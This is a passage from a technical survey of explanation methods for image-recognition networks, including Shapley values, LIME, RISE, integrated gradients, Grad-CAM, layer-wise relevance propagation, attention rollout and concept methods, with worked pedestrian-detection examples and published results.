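The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. With two regions, there are two orders. The body adds 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.60. The crossing adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25.

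| Method | Body | Crossing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Removing one region at a time | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual rise in the score. The body and the crossing together raise the score by 0.10 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Removing one region at a time counts this 0.10 twice, once for each region, whereas the Shapley values split it evenly between the two.

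Lundberg and Lee call this agreement with the model's output local accuracy. They also require that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. They treat v as given, but for images v depends on how the engineer hides a region.

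The formula needs a score for every combination of regions. With 50 patches there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a million billion. KernelSHAP avoids querying them all by fitting a linear model to a sample, as LIME does, but with different weights. If k of M patches are visible, the weight is

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) · k · (M − k) ].

This weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so KernelSHAP makes the linear model match the network exactly on the empty and the complete image. In the pedestrian example, the constant must therefore be 0.05 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.85. The other two copies alone would give coefficients of 0.55 for the body and 0.20 for the crossing, and their sum is 0.10 too low. Both copies have the same weight, so the regression adds 0.05 to each coefficient, which gives the Shapley values of 0.60 and 0.25.

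KernelSHAP gives nearly empty images as much weight as nearly complete ones. With ten patches, a copy with one or nine visible patches has 70 times the weight of a copy with five. LIME gives nearly empty images little weight, so KernelSHAP depends more than LIME on how the network reacts to images unlike real photographs.

### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion is older and simpler than either method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A sharp drop in probability meant that the square was covering something the network relied on.

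They also recorded the most probable label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label was "pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. This second map helps find weaknesses because it shows which mistake the network makes when part of the object is hidden, as when a pedestrian is behind a parked car.

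Occlusion fails when an image contains the same evidence twice. If two pedestrians stand side by side and either one is enough for a high score, covering one changes little, so both seem unimportant. The size of the square also matters, since a small one may leave too much of a large object visible and a large one blurs the map.

### Random masks: RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once in random combinations. RISE starts from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, crops it at a random offset and multiplies the image by the result. The smooth edges avoid sharp artificial borders, and the offsets keep the cells from always falling in the same places. After N masked copies, the importance of pixel λ is

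S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is how visible the pixel is in that copy, and E[M] is its average visibility. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if one ignores the smooth edges this is simply the average score of the copies in which the pixel is visible.

In the pedestrian example, the average is 0.75 for copies that show the body and 0.575 for copies that show the crossing. A patch of sky with no effect would still get 0.45, the average over all four combinations. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the map.

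In one of the paper's examples, a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and RISE traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of black sheep in the training data. A tester could check this by collecting photographs of black sheep and measuring how often the network calls them cows.

RISE beat both LIME and a sliding grey square on the insertion and deletion metrics. On ResNet50, the insertion scores were 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.662 for the square. But RISE used 8,000 queries per image and LIME used 1,000, so some of the advantage may come from the extra queries. Even with that many queries, RISE sometimes produced noisy maps, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

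### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best mask directly instead of averaging over random ones. Their mask m has a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel. Φ(x₀; m) is the image x₀ after deletion, and f_c is the network's score for class c. To delete evidence, they look for

m* = argmin over m of λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

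The first term is the amount deleted, multiplied by a constant λ, so the search favours a small deletion that lowers the score a lot. To preserve evidence, they look for a small part of the image that keeps the score high on its own:

m* = argmin over m of λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

The two searches can give different results. If a network can recognise a pedestrian from either the head or the legs, the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one. Deletion is better for finding all the evidence the network can rely on. Preservation shows how little evidence is enough, which is useful when a network detects pedestrians that aren't there.

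The search tends to exploit the network's quirks. In one photograph the mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Both lowered the score without removing the object. Fong and Vedaldi therefore changed the deletion objective to

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ), m))].

The middle term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels u, with β controlling how strongly. The last term averages the score over small random shifts τ, so a mask that works only at one exact position gains little. The method also enlarges the mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells.

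For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then covered each object by hand and found that the spoon did affect the score more. Spoons seemed to appear more often than jars in some of the training images they looked at, which may explain the result.

The smoothness that suppresses artefacts also makes the method weak on very small objects, which is a serious drawback when the object is a distant pedestrian. The method finds the mask with gradients, usually in 300 steps, so a tester who can see only a supplier's outputs can't run it in this form, although Fong and Vedaldi describe it as model-agnostic.

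### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

Removing a region from an image means filling it with something else, and the network's output then depends on the fill as well as on the missing content. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good network can often recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values, which are no more natural than grey.

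Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested eight fixed rules for choosing LIME's replacement colour, including black, the average colour of the patch and the average colour of its neighbours. On a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch under any of the eight rules. According to the paper, such failures can occur because the replacement is close to the original colour, so hiding the patch hardly changes the image, or because the outline of the patch reveals what was there.

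Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features, which means averaging over everything the hidden part could plausibly contain. This average is hard to compute, so in practice they assume that hidden and visible features are independent, although neighbouring patches of a street scene plainly are not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP makes this assumption by default and depends on it for correctness.

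Inpainting comes closer to the definition. A second network, trained to complete images, fills each gap with something that fits the surroundings. Lindl and colleagues added an inpainting network called LaMa to LIME and named the result LILI. They compared it with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network. The distance in the table measures how much the altered images differ from real photographs in the features a classifier extracts.

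| Method | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (maximum 1) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.72 | about 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.85 | about 12 |

LIME-G's images were further from real photographs than those LIME made with plain patches, so inpainting helps only if it is done well. LILI did identify the plaster. It also scored best on a test that crops the image to the highlighted area and checks whether the network still recognises the object, although its advantage over LIME was modest.

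Good inpainting can put the hidden object back. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa reconstructed the hidden fruit from a thin rim of red pixels at the edge of the patch. Widening the hidden area by a few pixels removed this rim. An inpainting network could also restore an object from its context, for example by filling the gap above a zebra crossing with another pedestrian. The score of the model being explained would then stay high, and the pedestrian's body would seem not to matter.

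Unnatural images also create an opening for deliberate deception, because a supplier can build a model that behaves differently on altered inputs.

### Stability and cost

According to *Green LIME* (2025), the most common criticism of LIME is that repeated runs on the same input give different explanations. This happens because each run draws new random copies. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, and averaging over many runs multiplies the number of queries. *Green LIME* instead uses statistical design of experiments to choose the copies, so it needs fewer queries. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists other remedies, including sampling groups of neighbouring patches together and drawing copies only from close to the original.

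The simplest way to make runs agree more closely is to use fewer patches. In experiments by Telnoff and colleagues, agreement between runs rose with the number of copies, and it rose faster when there were fewer patches. But larger patches can hide a small cue, so an engineer who merges patches for stability may miss the shortcut they are looking for.

KernelSHAP's errors also come from sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the features' effects simply add up, the sampled version is exact once the sample contains enough different combinations. Cases where regions interact, like the body and the crossing, are more difficult.

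*Adalina* (2026) derives an upper limit on the number of queries needed by an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. The limit grows as n log n / ε² for n features and a permitted error ε. The paper also introduces an estimator whose limit grows only as n / ε². Halving the permitted error quadruples either limit. With 50 patches, the logarithm is only about 4, so the constants matter just as much.

It is less clear how many queries a better choice of combinations would save. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that a variant called LeverageSHAP needs fewer queries than KernelSHAP to make one part of the error negligible. *Adalina* finds the same growth rate with and without that kind of sampling. The two analyses bound different quantities, so they don't contradict each other, but neither shows which variant needs fewer queries for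 a street scene.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. Lindl and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per explanation for LIME on a modern graphics processor. At that speed, LIME could explain 10,000 pedestrian images in about 12 hours, while LILI would need about 34. RISE with 8,000 masks would need 80 million queries for the same test set, which would be expensive if the supplier charges for each one. For LIME at least, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to explaining a whole test set, but someone still has to find a pattern in the 10,000 heatmaps.

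## Explanations computed from gradients and internal activations

A tester with access to a network's internals, not only its outputs, can compute a heatmap without hiding any part of the image. This avoids having to choose replacements for hidden pixels and usually takes far less time. The methods use gradients, which any software for training networks can compute, and activations, the values of the network's internal units for a given image.

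### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score for class c:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The gradient w contains one number for each colour value of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three numbers. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, whereas occlusion needs a separate query for every position of the square.

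The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, where a and b are pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, but a contributes only 0.3 to the score and b contributes 0.9.

Multiplying each gradient by the input value gives the right contributions in this example, but it also means that a pixel with the value 0 can never appear in the map (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball.

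### SmoothGrad

Maps of raw gradients look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. To illustrate this, they added invisible noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient changed considerably.

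SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps M_c of n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + N(0, σ²)).

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. They concede that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging would make the map tidier but less accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, which introduces further errors.

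### Integrated gradients

Gradients also fail to show an input's importance when the score has levelled off. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no importance, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce f to 0. A detector's score for a pedestrian in plain view can level off in the same way, so that slightly less evidence would not change it.

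Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ that contains no evidence, such as a black image. They average the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiply it by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in f.

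This agreement holds in general: the values for all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. An engineer can check the approximation by adding up the values in the map, and can use more points if the total is too far from F(x) − F(x′).

Shapley values also add up to the change in the score, but they can divide it differently than integrated gradients does. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs. Each input's Shapley value is one half, because neither input raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

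The baseline matters a great deal for vision systems that work at night. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat gets a score of 0 however much the network relies on it. A tester who suspects a weakness with dark clothing needs a different baseline, such as random noise, which Sundararajan and colleagues also consider a valid choice.

The method has exposed at least one fault, in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. Recognising this as odd took knowledge of chemistry. They traced it to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds.

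Integrated gradients takes many times as much computation as a plain gradient. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) avoided this extra computation by removing the constant terms, called biases, from every layer. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from a zero baseline to the input. One gradient multiplied by the input then gives the exact result. Developers have to build the network this way, so the method doesn't help a tester who is given a finished network with biases.

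### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with features instead of pixels. A convolutional network computes a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, because their features are the most specific to particular objects and the maps still record where those objects are.

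The idea comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each final feature map Aᵏ over its Z positions and then add up the averages with weights wₖ. The score of such a network is

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ ].

Changing the order of the sums shows what each position contributes, namely the expression in square brackets. Most networks don't end this way and have no such weights. Grad-CAM estimates them by averaging the gradient of the score over each map:

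αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for legs and one for wheels, and the average gradients of its "pedestrian" score with respect to these maps are 0.5 and −0.2, respectively.

| Part of the image | Legs | Wheels | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
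| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the map sometimes highlighted more than the intended object. But if the network missed the pedestrian, the wheels at the top right may be part of the reason, and the finished map doesn't show them. Averaging the gradients also loses information, because a feature that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another can end up with a weight close to zero.

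The map is coarse because it has as many cells as the feature maps have positions. The last convolutional layer of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used has 14 by 14 positions, and many newer networks have 7 by 7. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 or 32 pixels wide. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall would fill about four cells of the 7 by 7 map. This resolution is enough to distinguish the person from a car across the street, but not a knee from the pavement beside it. Software enlarges the map smoothly to the size of the image, which makes it look more precise than it is.

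To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the result of guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided backpropagation produces sharp images, but they are nearly the same for "cat" as for "dog", so the fine lines in the combined picture may have little to do with the class. Sharpness is generally a poor guide to how well a heatmap explains the network. *xAI-CV* notes that many saliency methods produce similar heatmaps even after researchers randomise the network's weights.

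Grad-CAM has remained popular because it takes little compute and works on many networks. The score y can be any output that has a gradient, and Seg-Grad-CAM uses this to explain segmentation. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) found that Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most of its measures.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to divide up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole score at the output and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. If unit i has activation aᵢ and is connected to unit j in the next layer with weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to that unit. Unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ back in proportion to these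 contributions, and each unit adds up what it receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 3/4 and 1/4 of that relevance, or 0.6 and 0.2. The shares always add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Positive relevance at a pixel is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

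Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, and dividing by it produces enormous values. The main variants of the rule tame them in different ways:

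| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24 | −23.2 | 0.8 |
| ε = 0.1 | 12 | −11.6 | 0.4 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 0.8 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| z⁺ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The γ rule enlarges positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing. The αβ rule distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions, and the z⁺ rule ignores the negative ones. Rules that give less weight to negative contributions produce less noisy maps, but those maps show less about what lowered the score.

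Engineers usually combine several rules in one network, but they don't agree on which rule to use in which layers. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) describes the basic rule as suited to the layers near the output and the ε rule to those in the middle, because the basic rule alone gives noisy maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns the γ rule to the upper layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) allows either γ or ε there and notes the drawback that users have to adjust the mixture to each dataset. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good settings. Two engineers can therefore apply LRP correctly to the same image and network and get different heatmaps.

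A more basic objection comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should have identical explanations. For inputs that are not negative, the following networks are identical in this sense:

- f = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, f and g both return 1. In f, the two inputs contribute 3 and −1, and LRP assigns them relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 if the constant receives none. In g, the inner step first reduces the 3 to 2, so the contributions and relevances are both 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions.

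Whether this counts against LRP depends on the purpose of the explanation. A difference between the explanations for f and g is an artefact to a tester who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels. It could still be informative to someone studying how a particular network computes its output, because the two networks reach the same result by different steps.

LRP takes only one forward and one backward pass. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) report that their LRP-based method takes seconds per image, while methods that alter the image many times take minutes. Their method also uses the relevance of units inside the network. LRP computes these values as it works back to the pixels, and concept relevance propagation turns them into separate heatmaps.

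### Why attention is a doubtful explanation

Many current vision systems are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the network updates each token with information from the others. To do this, it derives numbers called values from the tokens and averages them using attention weights, which add up to one. The original design has an extra class token, which the network uses to make its prediction.

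The weights seem to offer a ready-made explanation, since they show how much each patch feeds into the class token. Attention rollout combines them across layers. It averages the weights in each layer over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a matrix A, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I to account for the connections that bypass attention, and multiplies the results:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) · R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I.

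The row of the final matrix that belongs to the class token gives one score per patch.

An attention weight measures how much of a patch's value enters the average, but not how that value affects the score. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of road and 0.4 to a patch with legs. At full weight, the value from the road would raise the "pedestrian" score by 0.1, and the value from the legs would raise it by 2. The road patch then contributes 0.06 and the leg patch 0.8, about 13 times as much despite its lower attention weight.

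Rollout also gives the same map for every class, so it can't show why a network reported a car rather than a pedestrian. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) notes this limitation and weights the attention by gradients instead, an approach that dates back to 2021 work by Chefer and colleagues.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs. They recorded how often the pixel a method scored highest fell inside a box around the object. The objects were large and mostly central, so a random pixel would fall inside the box 61% of the time. Attention rollout reached 64% on a standard vision transformer, while an extension of LRP to attention reached 83%. Rollout was by far the most stable method when the image changed slightly, but mainly because its maps were nearly uniform.

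### Relevance rules for attention

LRP's original rules don't cover transformers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) identifies two obstacles that break conservation: attention weights depend on the input, and so do the averages that the network uses to normalise each token.

One solution is to treat the attention weights and normalisation as constant and pass all relevance back through the values. The resulting map shows which patches supplied the information, but not why their attention weights were so high.

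AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also explains the attention. It passes half the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The network computes these weights from raw scores Z with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. AttnLRP approximates this function by a straight line, which leads to

R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ · [ R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ · Σₖ R(Aᵢₖ) ].

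A raw score has relevance only if its attention weight received more or less than its proportional share of the relevance. This makes sense, because raising all the raw scores equally would not change the weights. But the formula doesn't conserve relevance. If all the raw scores in a row are equal, their relevance scores add up to zero, however much relevance came in.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that AttnLRP's treatment of attention retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they fixed the attention weights and used only the values. On one standard transformer, however, AttnLRP's treatment located the object better. Neither approach is clearly superior, since fixing the weights divides up the score more faithfully but AttnLRP takes more of the computation into account.

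Most newer transformers add operations that AttnLRP has no rules for, such as merging neighbouring patches. *HiLRP* covers them by reducing each design to four kinds of operation and giving each kind one rule. The four kinds are linear maps, products of two changing quantities, normalisations, and rearrangements. Without such rules, AttnLRP's relevance added up to zero on four of the five networks in the comparison and to about three times the score on the fifth. The hottest pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images, so people looking at the heatmaps would have had no reason to suspect that the relevance values were meaningless as shares of the score.

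HiLRP's totals at the pixels ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the score, so it also falls well short of full conservation. On one network, the total also depended heavily on γ, which the theory doesn't determine.

### Results do not carry over between networks

In the test of 13 methods, a method's rank on one network poorly predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the object in 98% of images on a conventional convolutional network and 100% on the Swin transformer. The figure was 55%, worse than random, on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a faster form of attention.

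The two papers disagree about the cause. According to *HiLRP*, this form of attention leaves no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. Nishankar and colleagues found a map of 7 by 7 positions in their benchmark, but its features were spread much more evenly over the image than Swin's. Their explanation is more convincing because they checked directly. If they are right, the software can produce a normal-looking heatmap without any error message.

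High scores on this test prove little. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the heat lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on Swin fell from 100% to 51%, and no method exceeded 60% on any network. Even this stricter measure counts only heat on the object, so an accurate heatmap scores badly if the network relies on the background. A network may have done so for a butterfly image that Sundararajan and colleagues show, where integrated gradients also highlighted part of the leaf. Choosing a method by how well it finds objects could therefore favour the one least likely to expose a spurious correlation.

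### What each method needs, costs and returns

At the speeds Nishankar and colleagues measured, processing 10,000 images of pedestrians would take under five minutes with Grad-CAM, 80 minutes with integrated gradients, and more than 30 hours with occlusion.

The times below are averages over their eight networks, except for attention rollout and AttnLRP, which they ran only on the standard vision transformer. Their time for SmoothGrad seems too low, since it is shorter than their time for a single plain gradient. LRP has no time because the standard LRP software did not run on any of the networks.

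| Method | What it needs | Passes through the network | Time per image | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients at the pixels | One forward, one backward | 32 ms | Sensitivity to each pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients at the pixels and a noise level | One of each per noisy copy, often 50 | 21 ms | Average sensitivity near the image |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the pixels and a baseline | 20 to 300 of each | 480 ms | Contributions that add up to the change from the baseline |
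| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of a late layer and their gradients | One forward, part of one backward | 27 ms | Coarse map of evidence for a class |
| LRP | Weights, activations and a rule for every kind of layer | One forward, one backward | – | Evidence for and against a class, adding up to roughly the score |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights and a class token | One forward | 41 ms | One score per patch, the same for every class |
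| AttnLRP | As for LRP, with rules for attention | One forward, one backward | 57 ms | Evidence for and against a class, including the effect of attention |

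## Explanations by concepts and by counterfactual images

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced an output, but it doesn't show which property of those parts mattered. If the heatmap highlights a pedestrian's coat, the network may depend on the coat's colour, outline or texture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises birds. Its heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, was brightest on the head, but the heatmaps for other birds nearly always highlighted the head or upper body too.

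To find a systematic weakness, an engineer needs a property that describes a slice of the data, such as "pedestrians in dark coats", and a bright patch on one photograph does not provide this. Concept-based methods try to name the property, and counterfactual images show it by changing it.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by supplying pictures of it. Their method, TCAV, has six steps:

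1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. For some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept.
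4. For each image x of a class, such as "zebra", calculate how fast the class score h rises when the layer's activations f(x) move in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

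Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "zebra crossing" is (0.8, 0.6). An engineer tests it on four images of pedestrians.

| Image | Gradient of the "pedestrian" score | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| C | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.12 |
| D | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.02 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Image D counts as much as image A, although its sensitivity is 23 times smaller. A high score therefore means that the concept raises the class score for most images, even if only slightly.

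The repetition in step 6 is necessary because even a meaningless collection of images produces a vector. If the layer feeds directly into the class score through fixed weights, the gradient is the same for every image, so any direction scores either 0 or 1. Repeated runs with meaningless images will produce both scores, while a real concept should get the same score nearly every time. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test ruled it out.

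The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, arms for dumbbells and "female" for aprons. The apron result suggests checking images of men in aprons, but TCAV does not measure whether the network makes more mistakes on them.

A vector can also capture something other than what its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so part of what the vector captures is evidently suits.

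To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with written captions that named the class with varying reliability. They removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people shown saliency maps from two of these networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

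In a medical test, TCAV came closer to explaining an actual error. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV found that aneurysms typical of moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the "mild" grade. A doctor wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight. But the finding only shows that aneurysms raise the network's output for "mild". They would explain the error only if they raised its output for "moderate" by more.

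TCAV's main limitation for finding unknown faults is that somebody has to think of the concept first. For example, an engineer who does not suspect that watermarks affect the model will not collect pictures of them to test.

### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from the network's own units instead of a list of concepts. It changes the backward pass of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Achtibat and colleagues select some units in a layer, set the relevance of the others to zero and continue back to the pixels:

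Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ(x | θ).

This is LRP's basic rule with one new factor, δⱼ, which is 1 if unit j belongs to the selected set θ and 0 otherwise. The term zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. Layers with no selected units pass on all relevance. In a convolutional network, the selection usually consists of whole channels, each of which is one feature map.

For example, suppose a "pedestrian" score of 2.0 is propagated back to a layer with three channels. The channel for legs receives 1.2, the one for heads 0.5 and the one for stripes on the road 0.3. An ordinary heatmap merges all three. If the engineer keeps only the stripes channel, the heatmap shows the zebra crossing, and its values add up to 0.3, or 15% of the score, provided the propagation rule conserves relevance. The heatmaps of the three channels add up to the ordinary one, so the method only splits the original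 explanation.

For the northern flicker, the most relevant channel responded to dotted texture, mainly on the bird's body. Channels for a red spot and for black eyes accounted for the bright area on the head.

People choose these names by looking at reference images for each channel. These are usually the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, because a strongly active channel may have no effect on the output if later layers do not use it.

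One example of the difference is a VGG-16 network, an older convolutional design, that had learned to use a watermark as evidence for the class "safe". The images that most activated the responsible channels suggested that the channels detected white strokes in general. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network used the channels to detect written characters. One of these channels also contributed to the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose photographs carried similar watermarks. For pumas and spider's webs, the same channel responded to whiskers and threads, which are valid evidence for those classes.

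Achtibat and colleagues switched off the channels for the watermark one after another and found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but did not decide the outcome. With CRP, they had found a spurious correlation that caused no error, at least in this image.

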